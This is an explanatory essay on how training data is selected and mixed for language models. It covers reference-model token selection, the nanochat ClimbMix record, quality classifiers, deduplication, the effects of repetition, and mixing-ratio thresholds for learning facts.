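Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on OpenWebMath itself, with no special data, and used it to select tokens from the same corpus. The small model then gained at most 3.3 points on six of the tests, compared with 22.6 points when they used the curated reference data. The curated data probably explains most of this gap, but the scoring rule may explain some of it, because the version without curated data used only the reference model's loss and uncertainty.

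Evans and colleagues found the same pattern with images. JEST scored 0.3 points higher than random batches when its reference model was trained on a billion loosely filtered pairs, and 2.7 points higher when the reference was trained on 100 million strictly filtered pairs. The final model also outperformed its reference. On eight tests, JEST averaged 78.2%, compared with 76.4% for SigLIP and 70.2% for the best reference model. A small, clean dataset can evidently help select useful examples from a large, messy one, even when the clean dataset is too narrow to train a good general model by itself.

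This kind of selection can also narrow what the model learns. In the mathematics experiments, loss rose significantly on the tokens that Rho-1 left out. The small model gained 23.4 points on grade-school word problems but only 1.7 on a broader set of science and mathematics questions, where it still scored about as well as guessing.

### A retest with a fixed time budget

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods for making training faster. Two of them, RHO-LOSS and selective backprop, choose training examples, with selective backprop favouring those with the highest loss. Layer stacking and layer dropping change the model's layers during training, while Lion and Sophia replace the rule for updating its parameters. Each method ran for 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and the learning rate finished decaying by the end of that time.

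The learning rate is usually lowered toward the end of a training run, and much of the final improvement appears only then. While the rate is high, each update overshoots a little, so the parameters keep moving around a good solution. A model halfway through a long schedule therefore performs worse than one trained for the same number of steps on a schedule that ends there.

Suppose an ordinary run and a run using a new method both take 100,000 steps and finish with a loss of 2.0. The new method's steps are faster, so it finishes in 60 hours instead of 100. At hour 60, the ordinary run still has a high learning rate and a loss of 2.2, and the researcher reports a 1.7-fold speed-up. But if the ordinary run's learning rate had been scheduled to decay over 60 hours, it might have reached 2.02 by then, and almost all of the speed-up would disappear.

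Kaddour and colleagues observed this problem in the original papers on four of the six methods, including selective backprop but not RHO-LOSS. However, Mindermann and colleagues give a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for their RHO-LOSS image experiments and mention no decay. With decay, random shuffling might have reached the same accuracy sooner.

The retest of data selection used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, in a version with 120 million parameters. These are the average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

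| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours, selection free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 77.2 |

The differences at 24 hours are within the variation between runs, but loss on held-out text was clearly worse with selection, at 2.16 for RHO-LOSS and 2.10 for random batches. Neither method beat random batches on held-out loss with two other training corpora. The comparison somewhat favored RHO-LOSS, because Kaddour and colleagues counted the computation for scoring candidates with the model in training but not any of the reference model's computation.

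The last column also excludes the computation used for scoring, so every method makes the same number of updates. This is the case Mindermann and colleagues had in mind when they proposed scoring on extra machines. RHO-LOSS had a slightly lower held-out loss than random batches, 2.19 against 2.21, but a lower GLUE score. The chosen examples were hardly better than random ones, so the computation used for selection can't be the whole explanation for the missing speed-up.

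One possible reason is that the main GLUE runs did not complete one pass through their web text. Training on Clothing-1M lasted for many epochs, so there were far more examples that the model had already learned and could skip. RHO-LOSS is also good at avoiding wrong labels, which are a bigger problem in a labelled image collection than in ordinary text.

The retest is good evidence against using RHO-LOSS to pretrain small language models on a tight budget. It doesn't refute the results on noisy photographs, and Kaddour and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to much longer training. They also published before JEST and Rho-1 appeared. The decay problem doesn't explain JEST's advantage over SigLIP, since Evans and colleagues compared it with SigLIP's final result. JEST still had a high learning rate when it matched the 3-billion-example baseline after 1 billion examples, so the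 comparison was biased against JEST. The retest also didn't cover reference models trained on curated data, which is where JEST and Rho-1 seem to get most of their gains.

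## Swapping one web corpus for another

A developer can select examples once before training, instead of during it, and publish them as a new corpus. Anyone can then switch to that corpus by changing a few lines of training code.

The clearest public record of such a switch comes from nanochat, open-source code that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote for training small language models. Its *Leaderboard* tracks the shortest time needed to train a model that beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 sets of test questions on which guessing scores about zero. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for seven days in 2019. Every leaderboard run uses one machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

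| Date in 2026 | Hours | CORE | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 0.2585 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 0.2578 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 0.2602 | Larger batches |
| 3 March | 2.02 | 0.2571 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | 0.2690 | Many small changes found by an AI agent |

In the March run, Karpathy replaced FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, with ClimbMix, a corpus from NVIDIA. The record fell by 0.74 hours, while the previous two entries had lowered it by 0.13 and 0.15 hours.

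### What the nanochat record measures

Besides changing the dataset, Karpathy cut the network from 26 layers to 24 and raised the number of training tokens per parameter from 8.25 to 9.5. The step counts and ratios in his log imply that the February model had about 918 million parameters (by nanochat's count, which leaves some out) and trained on 7.6 billion tokens, while the March model had 730 million and trained on 6.9 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, training compute fell from $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ to $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a factor of 1.37. Training time fell by the same factor, so the reduction in compute accounts for the whole speedup.

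The January run had 24 layers, like the March run, but used 1.26 times as many tokens per parameter (12) to pass GPT-2. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a slightly better model for the same number of steps, so a compute multiplier of 1.3 or 1.4 for the dataset seems about right. That is a large step on this leaderboard, but it is closer to the multipliers of 1.2 that Amodei calls regular than to the occasional 2.

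The result is also noisy. Karpathy ran the March configuration seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Only four of the seven runs beat GPT-2, and without the best one the average would have fallen below the target. The February record scored 0.2602, so it may have been able to reach the target with less training, in which case the comparison overstates the dataset's advantage. On the other hand, Karpathy found that reading the new data files in a different random order gave slightly better results, and that the default order happened to be one of the worse ones. He had not expected this, because the documents were already fully shuffled, and he did not explain it.

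Karpathy had tried many times to change the dataset, but FineWeb, DCLM (the corpus from the DataComp-LM project) and the data behind the Olmo models all made results worse. ClimbMix improved them immediately. According to Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026), a second-hand account of his post on X, this made him slightly suspicious that Goodhart's law was at work, meaning that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. He read the ClimbMix paper and thought it looked legitimate.

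Validation loss fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte, but the held-out text changed along with the training text, so the drop doesn't show that the new corpus is better. According to nanochat's log, the two numbers aren't comparable.

Later records did not come from changing the dataset. The record fell to 1.80 hours after about 700 automated experiments on a smaller model. About 20 changes from those experiments carried over to the larger model, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026). Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, a software vendor's blog post, put the record at 1.65 hours in March. lzwjava's *NanoChat Training Summary and Status*, an AI-generated page from June, gives the same figure.

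### How NVIDIA made ClimbMix

Most methods for combining data sources need labelled sources, such as books, code and encyclopedias. Web pages don't come with such labels. NVIDIA's *CLIMB* (2025) describes a way to create the groups automatically and then search for the best proportions:

1. A language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers like those behind the prototype scores for photographs.
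2. A clustering algorithm groups documents with similar embeddings, and the researchers drop the poor clusters and merge the rest into about 20.
3. The program draws some candidate mixtures, each a set of 20 weights that add up to 100%, and trains a small proxy model on each one.
4. It fits a predictor, which takes the 20 weights as input and estimates the benchmark score of a model trained on that mixture.
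5. The predictor scores many untried mixtures at almost no cost, and the program trains new proxy models only on those that look promising. Their results improve the predictor, and the cycle repeats.

The main search had three rounds, with 64, 32 and 16 proxy models. Testing every combination would be impossible, since even two possible levels for each of the 20 clusters give about a million combinations. The search found a very uneven mixture. Three clusters, on subjects such as technology, mathematics, law, biotechnology, chemistry and agriculture, make up 18% of the text in the pool but 65% of the chosen mixture. Film and literary criticism falls from 3% to 0.2%, and the cluster on public safety and political history from 7% to 0.5%.

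NVIDIA tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model averaged 56.5% on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Training it on another 40 billion tokens raised that average to 57.9% with a random mixture and 60.4% with the CLIMB mixture, a gain nearly three times as large. Two earlier methods for setting the weights, DoReMi and RegMix, achieved much of the same improvement, reaching 59.2% and 59.4%.

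The pool also explains part of ClimbMix's quality. According to ASAP Seminar's *CLIMB talk*, the pool began with 300 billion tokens from a corpus called SmolLM and 1 trillion from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's own filtered web text. Language models had written or rewritten half of the Nemotron-CC portion. ClimbMix therefore carries over some knowledge from larger models, and nanochat's two hours don't include the compute spent on those models or on the search. Most of the SmolLM corpus is text from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus Karpathy replaced with ClimbMix, so the two overlap.

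### Classifiers that decide which pages to keep

Both of ClimbMix's source datasets had already passed through quality classifiers, which had produced larger gains than the nanochat switch. Using such classifiers became standard in 2024 through FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM.

Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To pick out the educational pages, its researchers used the language model Llama 3 70B to grade about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because it would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to predict the grades and ran it over the whole corpus. Keeping only pages with a predicted grade of at least 3 removed 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

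The comparison used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from one corpus. The filtered text raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu also needed roughly a tenth as many tokens to match the MMLU scores of models trained on two older corpora, C4 and Dolma. This reduction was measured on one test against weak baselines, and it is so large partly because MMLU scores for models of this size rise slowly with training, as SigLIP's accuracy did.

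Running the classifier over FineWeb took about 6,000 H100 GPU hours, while the two-hour nanochat record took 16. If Karpathy had made FineWeb-Edu for his own use, the filtering alone would have taken as much GPU time as about 370 record runs, so filtering at this scale is worthwhile only if many training runs share the dataset.

DataComp-LM set up a competition in which the model and training program are fixed and entrants change only the data, drawn from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The CORE score that nanochat uses comes from this project. The organisers' best filter was a simple fastText classifier, which adds up a score for the words and word pairs on a page. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the corpus.

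The choice of "good" examples made a large difference. These are the CORE scores, in per cent, of 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens:

| Examples of good text given to the classifier | CORE |
|---|---|
| Answers to instructions, mostly written by GPT-4, and popular posts from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
| A mixture like the trusted sources behind GPT-3 | 37.5 |
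| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 34.7 |

Wikipedia, which most people would probably have picked as an example of good text, came third. It scored 5.3 points below the best examples, although the classifier, the pool and the share of text kept were all the same. With the best examples, the score fell from 41.0 to 38.7 when the filter kept 20% of the text instead of 10%.

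The organisers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this corpus. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the best previous model with public training data, and used 40% less compute. It also came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. This last comparison is weaker evidence for the quality of the data than it seems, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for a model of its size. Meta did so because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use than a larger one that performs as well.

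DCLM also did better than FineWeb-Edu in the organisers' own tests at 7 billion parameters, but Karpathy found it worse on the same CORE benchmark with a model about a tenth of that size. The ranking of two corpora can evidently depend on the model and the length of training, possibly because a small model trained briefly benefits more from plain, textbook-like pages.

### Removing duplicates from the whole web

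Common Crawl revisits many pages, so its successive snapshots share a lot of text. Developers usually remove these duplicates because repeated text wastes computation and makes models more likely to memorise it. To find near-copies, they usually use MinHash, which gives each page a set of short fingerprints based on its word sequences. They then drop pages whose fingerprints largely match those of another page.

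Removing more duplicates did not give Hugging Face's researchers the better corpus they expected. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting from each one every page that also appeared in a newer one. This left about 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them did no better than models trained on text with all the duplicates left in.

To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013, which the procedure had reduced from about 490 billion tokens to 31 billion. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the deleted text, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text performed better. The remaining pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

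Full deduplication kept a page from 2013 only if no later snapshot contained it. Because good pages tend to stay online, this removed many of them from the older snapshots. The researchers then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced clearly better models. A good article that stayed online for 20 snapshots now counted 20 times, while a spam page that soon disappeared counted once. In effect, keeping these duplicates weighted pages roughly by quality, which full deduplication had prevented.

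The test runs may have made the duplicates look less harmful than they are. Each run used about 350 billion of the corpus's 20 trillion tokens, or 1.75%. A run of that length would include, on average, only 0.35 copies of an article that appears 20 times in the corpus, so the model got more good articles and hardly any repetition. Training on the whole corpus would include all 20 copies.

### When the clean text runs out

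Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that this repetition can reverse the ranking of two datasets. They trained CLIP models, which match images with captions, on two versions of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. One version was the whole pool, and the other was the roughly 10% of pairs whose captions best fit their images, as selected by a popular filter called LAION.

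After 128 million training examples, the filtered data led by 7.5 percentage points on average over 18 tasks. The lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool was better. By that point, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. How strict a second filter should be also depended on compute. Keeping the top 10–20% worked best for a run of 32 million examples, and keeping 40% for one of 640 million.

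Goyal and colleagues model this with a scaling law whose exponent weakens with repetition. If we leave out the part of the error that no amount of training can remove, the error after $n$ new examples is $y = an^{b}$. The exponent $b$ is negative, and better data has a more negative one. When the model has already seen the data $k$ times, the exponent becomes

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

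where $\tau$ is the number of repetitions after which the data is half as useful.

Suppose an unfiltered pool contains 100 million examples and has an exponent of −0.20. A strict filter keeps 10 million with an exponent of −0.30, and a mild filter keeps 30 million with an exponent of −0.25. Let $a = 1$, count $n$ in millions, and let every repetition halve the exponent ($\tau = 1$). These numbers are invented, and the decay is deliberately fast. With the strict filter, the error after the first pass is $10^{-0.30} = 0.50$. The second pass doubles $n$ with an exponent of only −0.15, which multiplies the error by $2^{-0.15} = 0.90$ and reduces it to 0.45. The third multiplies it by $1.5^{-0.075} = 0.97$, and later passes barely reduce it.

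| Examples seen | Strict filter | Mild filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | **0.50** | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 20 million | **0.45** | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 50 million | 0.43 | **0.40** | 0.46 |
| 100 million | 0.43 | **0.38** | 0.40 |
| 200 million | 0.43 | 0.38 | **0.37** |

Each option is best at some budget. A researcher who compared them at 20 million examples would correctly report a clear win for strict filtering at that budget, but strict filtering would be the wrong choice for a run ten times longer. A compute multiplier measured on a short run can therefore fall below 1 on a long one, even with the same data and filter.

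The experiments used images and captions, and CLIP models often train on the same data for 30 or 40 passes, which language models rarely do. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that repeating text more than about four times adds little compared with new text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so training on 15 trillion, as Meta did for Llama 3, would take between 11 and 12 passes. Nanochat, by contrast, trains on about 7 billion of ClimbMix's 400 billion tokens, less than 2%, so its record isn't evidence of how the corpus would do in a long run.

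NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC, the largest source for ClimbMix, for long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nemotron-CC* that discarding 90% of the web leaves too little text for a 15-trillion-token run. They combined several classifiers, so that a page could qualify in more than one way, and used language models to rewrite some of the text. The full corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens matched DCLM on MMLU and contained four times as many distinct tokens of original web text. A smaller, high-quality part beat DCLM by 5.6 points after 1 trillion tokens of training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU.

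Later results are mixed on whether milder filters are better. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that repeating a strictly filtered corpus up to ten times could beat a single pass over a corpus ten times larger, if they adjusted the training settings for repetition. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, from a project that trains language models in public, report the opposite result from a similar comparison: "There's no data like more data." These results suggest that the crossover exists for text too, but that where it falls depends on how well the developer has tuned training for repeated data. Ten passes over FineWeb-Edu would nearly cover a 15-trillion-token run, so a strict filter may remain useful for longer than the four-pass rule implies.

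### Better text, or text that resembles the test

Karpathy's suspicion applies to all of these corpora, because their makers chose between filters by looking at benchmark scores. In the search that produced ClimbMix, NVIDIA scored its proxy models on PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), the easier part of ARC, and HellaSwag (which asks for the most likely continuation of a description). All three are part of CORE, nanochat's target score, and HellaSwag counts twice, so 4 of CORE's 22 results come from tests that NVIDIA used in choosing the data.

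ClimbMix probably did not simply fit those tests. The search could set only 20 weights, which is far too few to memorise any answers. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, the CLIMB mixture also beat the random mixture by an average of 2.4 points on three tests that the search had not used, close to its 2.5-point lead on the three target tests. But the unused tests were also multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and one of them was the harder part of ARC.

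CLIMB's advantage is less clear on plain text prediction. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on DoReMi's mixture, which does not target benchmark questions, scored 1.2 points lower on those questions than the model trained on CLIMB's. But it was slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text and at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. At 350 million parameters, DoReMi was ahead on Wikipedia and CLIMB on LAMBADA. The differences in text prediction are small, but they suggest that part of CLIMB's advantage is specific to the kind of question it was tuned on.

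FineWeb-Edu shows a similar trade-off. When Hugging Face's researchers raised the required grade above 3, scores on knowledge and reasoning tests improved further, but scores fell markedly on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. This suggests that the grade doesn't measure quality in general. A stricter cutoff favors school-like text, which helps with school-like questions, over pages about things like cooking or bicycle repair, which help with common sense.

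The winning examples in DataComp-LM, which were answers to instructions and simple explanations, fit this pattern too. They look much more like answers to test questions than encyclopedia articles do. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain, since removing pages that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score. Resemblance in style may still explain part of it, but that isn't necessarily a fault. People mostly use language models to get questions answered, so text that explains things clearly may be better for that purpose.

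Nait Saada and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of quality more directly in *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They found that training a model on text chosen by a classifier of this kind improved its benchmark results, but didn't necessarily make it better at predicting the small set of good documents that the classifier had learned to recognise. Their explanation is that the classifier gives higher scores to the good documents that differ most from ordinary web pages, so the selected text resembles those documents more than the rest of the set.

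The gains from filtering seem real, but they cover a narrower range of tests than the word "quality" implies. The same filter can have a large multiplier on exam questions and a multiplier below 1 on another test. For nanochat, a fairer check would be to train one model on each corpus and compare their losses on text from neither corpus, including text on subjects that ClimbMix barely covers, such as film and politics.

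## Raising the share of one source past a threshold

NVIDIA's ClimbMix contains very little film and literary criticism, so a model trained on it presumably knows less about films. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) shows that such a loss can be abrupt when the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from one source, falls below a threshold. In its experiments, a small language model learned almost nothing from a source that made up a quarter of its training text, but learned more than half of the source's facts when the share was 45%.

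### Invented people in ordinary web text

Gu and colleagues used biographies of invented people, because the web text may also contain facts about real ones. They followed *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), in which a program gives each invented person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and inserts these details into sentence templates. Gu and colleagues mixed such biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

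The researchers tested a model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "was born on", and checking whether it completed the fact correctly. Because the details are random, a model can't infer someone's employer from their university, and must have memorised the employer to complete the fact correctly.

| Model | Biographies' share of training tokens | Facts recalled |
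|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 25% | 0.8% |
| 70 million parameters | 30% | 7.3% |
| 70 million parameters | 45% | 58.1% |
| 410 million parameters | 30% | close to 0% |
| 410 million parameters | 40% | about 80% |

The larger model's threshold is no lower than the smaller one's because the larger model had four times as many people to learn, so each person appeared less often. When Gu and colleagues varied the size of the model and kept the biographies and the ratio fixed, recall also stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly.

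More training did not make up for a low share of biographies. At a ratio of 0.2, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens. About 102 billion of those tokens were biographies of 320,000 people, so the model must have processed each person's details thousands of times. By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li found that about 1,000 exposures to each fact were enough to fill a model to capacity when it trained only on biographies.

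The loss on the biographies also changes abruptly, so the threshold isn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. "Phase transition" may still be too strong for the smaller model, whose recall rises over a wide range of ratios rather than jumping at a single ratio. Those figures also average only three random seeds, and the evidence is thinner for the largest models, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion.

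### Competition for capacity

Even a small model has room for this many people, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the result. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In their version of the dataset, each birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify, and the other details bring the total to about 47 bits per person, leaving out the name. The details of 320,000 people therefore come to about 15 million bits, while a model with 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million.

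Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable items. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, and capacity that stores biographies can't also store patterns from web text. The best model therefore uses its capacity where it lowers that average loss most.

Let $M$ be the model's capacity, $m$ the part of it that stores biographies, and $r$ the mixing ratio. $F(M-m)$ is the lowest loss on web text that a model can reach with the remaining capacity. All the invented people appear equally often, so each unit of capacity lowers the loss on biographies by the same amount, $p$, until the model has stored everything about them. If $L_0$ is the loss on biographies when it has stored nothing, the total loss is

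$$L(m) = (1-r)\,F(M-m) + r\,(L_0 - p\,m)$$

Storing the first few facts lowers this total only if

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\;p > -F'(M)$$

where $-F'(M)$ is the amount by which the last unit of capacity lowers the loss on web text. If the inequality fails, the best model stores no biographies at all. Since every fact is worth the same, they all become worth storing at nearly the same ratio, which is why recall can jump.

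Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 9 (in arbitrary units) or the loss on web text by 3. If biographies make up 24% of the training data, using the unit for biographies lowers the total loss by $0.24 \times 9 = 2.16$, and using it for web text lowers the total by $0.76 \times 3 = 2.28$, so web text is the better use. At 26%, the figures are 2.34 and 2.22, so biographies are the better use. The two reductions are equal at 25%, which is the critical mixing ratio.

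The inequality doesn't include the number of training tokens. Longer training brings a model closer to the best use of its capacity, but below the critical ratio, the best use devotes none of it to the biographies.

### Larger models have lower thresholds

A larger model has already captured the most common patterns in web text, so its last unit of capacity is worth less there and a rarer source can compete for it. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, $F(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$, then $-F'(M) = \alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives the critical ratio $r_c$:

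$$\frac{r_c}{1-r_c} = \frac{\alpha A}{p}\; M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

When $r_c$ is small, the left side is almost equal to $r_c$, so the critical ratio follows a power law. With $\alpha = 0.283$ and capacity proportional to the number of parameters, the ratio should scale as model size to the power $-1.283$. Gu and colleagues tested this by finding how often a fact had to appear before models of different sizes learned it. They measured an exponent of $-1.152$, which is reasonably close.

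Suppose the model in the example has 100 million parameters and the biographies stay the same. The formula then gives these critical ratios for other sizes:

| Parameters | Predicted exponent (1.283) | Measured exponent (1.152) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 45% | 43% |
| 100 million | 25% | 25% |
| 200 million | 12% | 13% |
| 400 million | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 billion | 1.7% | 2.3% |

At a share of 8%, the source would be useless to the 200-million-parameter model but valuable to the one twice its size. A developer who tried this mixture on the smaller model would reasonably conclude that the source was not worth including. This is a problem for any method that uses small proxy models to choose mixtures.

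Raising the share from 30% to 40% took the 410-million-parameter model from almost no recall to about 80%, but the formula implies that a modest increase in compute would have had the same effect. According to the formula, a model 1.4 to 1.5 times larger would do as well at 30% as this one did at 40%. Training it on the same number of tokens would take 1.4 to 1.5 times the compute.

The formula also predicts a steeper climb than the one Gu and colleagues observed. Each stored fact takes capacity from web text, which makes the capacity left for web text more valuable, so the ratio has to rise slightly before the next fact is worth storing. In the example, if the biographies would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, the model should start storing them at 25% and finish at 28%. The real 70-million-parameter model started at about the same point but was still far from finished at 45%. The theory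 describes a learner that always finds the best allocation, and ordinary training apparently only approximates this.

### Teaching more by showing fewer facts

The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, which a developer can change without adding tokens. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

One method is to discard some of the facts at random while keeping the source's share of the mixture the same. In one test, a model trained on the full set recalled 0.42% of the facts, and training on a random subset raised this to 39.81%. But the subset had to be small enough. Keeping 62.5% of the facts raised recall to only 1.22%.

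The inequality explains both the gain and the sudden failure. If a developer keeps a fraction $s$ of the facts, each one appears $1/s$ times as often, and storing it lowers the loss by $p/s$ per unit of capacity. In the example, a source with a 15% share is below the critical ratio of 25%, so the model learns nothing from it. The facts become worth storing once

$$s < \frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{9}{3} \approx 0.53$$

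With half of the facts, the ideal model learns every fact it sees, or 50% of the original set. With 60%, it learns none. With a quarter, it learns only 25%, because the remaining facts appear more often than they need to. The best subset is therefore the largest one that still clears the threshold, but with a slightly larger subset the model would learn nothing. A developer who doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies should probably choose a smaller subset, even though the model will learn somewhat fewer facts.

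The other remedy, compact rephrasing, keeps all the facts and adds short versions of them, such as a bare list of a person's details. This also improved recall at ratios where the original text alone had failed. Suppose a biography takes 80 tokens and its short version takes 20. If short versions replace a quarter of the biography tokens, 800 tokens that held 10 biographies now hold 7.5 full ones and 10 short ones. Each person appears 1.75 times as often, and the critical ratio in the example falls from 25% to 16%. Compact rephrasing takes more work than random subsampling because someone has to decide which facts in a document matter and extract them, which is trivial for invented biographies but requires judgement for a history book.

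### Why small models forget rare material

The capacity argument describes the best possible model but doesn't explain how training reaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They start with a simplified network that learns several regression tasks at once and has room for $N$ features. They prove a version of the knapsack rule, that the best such network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task.

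They then tracked training and found that a small network learns a little when a batch contains examples of a rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrite that learning before the next rare examples arrive. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely. Its updates for those tasks then become weak, so what it learns about the rare task accumulates.

To check this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two artificial tasks to the training text, including one that required comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks. These models also got held-out examples right, so they had learned the rule rather than just memorising cases. The tasks took up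 a far smaller share of the text than the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments, probably because a single rule covers thousands of examples, so learning it lowers the loss a lot for the capacity it uses. There is no reason to expect a critical ratio of 25% or 30% for other kinds of material.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in larger groups, with gaps of up to 100 batches. The wider the gap, the worse the models did on the task. The mixture was the same, so capacity alone would not explain the difference. The timing of rare data therefore matters as well as its share.

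Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that capacity isn't the only limit on how much useful knowledge a model stores. They trained models on a mixture of one part useful biographies to seven parts junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Longer training mostly solved the problem here but barely helped in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The type of junk may explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of a huge number of other invented people, and storing facts that hardly ever recur does little to reduce the loss. In the inequality, $-F'(M)$ would be close to zero, so the model would eventually store the useful facts, whereas web text always has some further regularity worth learning.

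Allen-Zhu and Li found a third remedy, which is to put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 exposures, this shrank the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. The token doesn't make any fact more frequent, so the knapsack argument doesn't explain such a large effect. It presumably helps the model learn to separate text worth memorising from the rest, as a web address at the start of each page might. Their experiment doesn't show whether the token would also lower a threshold that longer training can't overcome.

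### Thresholds in real text

The biographies are an extreme case, because every fact in them is equally frequent and unrelated to any other text. Gu and colleagues also looked for thresholds in less artificial material. In one experiment, they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line through two points, and the models again learned little until the exercises exceeded a certain share of the training data. A threshold can therefore apply to a procedure as well as to a list of facts, although this procedure was still a single, uniform skill added to other text.

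The researchers tested real knowledge with PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity on Wikipedia. Among published language models, larger ones could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity needed fell roughly as a power law with model size. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because Wikipedia popularity is only a proxy for how often a fact appeared in the training data. The two remedies also worked on Wikipedia biographies of real people.

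A developer who gradually raises the share of Wikipedia or of a set of textbooks may still never see a jump, because such sources contain facts of very different frequencies and each fact has its own threshold. Suppose facts are ranked from most to least common, and frequency is proportional to rank to the power −1.2. Raising the source's share by a tenth would then bring about 8% more facts above the threshold. Total knowledge grows smoothly even though each of these facts goes from unlearned to learned.

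*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) makes the same argument for model size. It assumes that a model recalls only facts that are frequent enough, and that frequencies follow a power law, as they roughly do in natural language. The share of facts recalled then follows a smooth power law in the number of parameters. The data can confirm only the combined exponent, not the separate assumptions behind it, so a smooth curve is compatible with thresholds for individual facts but doesn't prove they exist. The smallest models, unlike the larger ones, invented answers that fitted a template instead of giving partly correct ones, as if their capacity for such facts were effectively zero.

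Some skills seem to have no threshold even when researchers measure them separately. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested whether models avoid phrases that sound wrong because speakers always use another form, such as "explain me this" where speakers say "explain this to me". Across Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, performance improved steadily, following a power law with an exponent of 0.092. Gu and colleagues used the same model family, so the smoothness must come from the skill or its data and not from the architecture. Evidence about which phrases are normal is spread throughout ordinary text, and a model can learn it one verb at a time.

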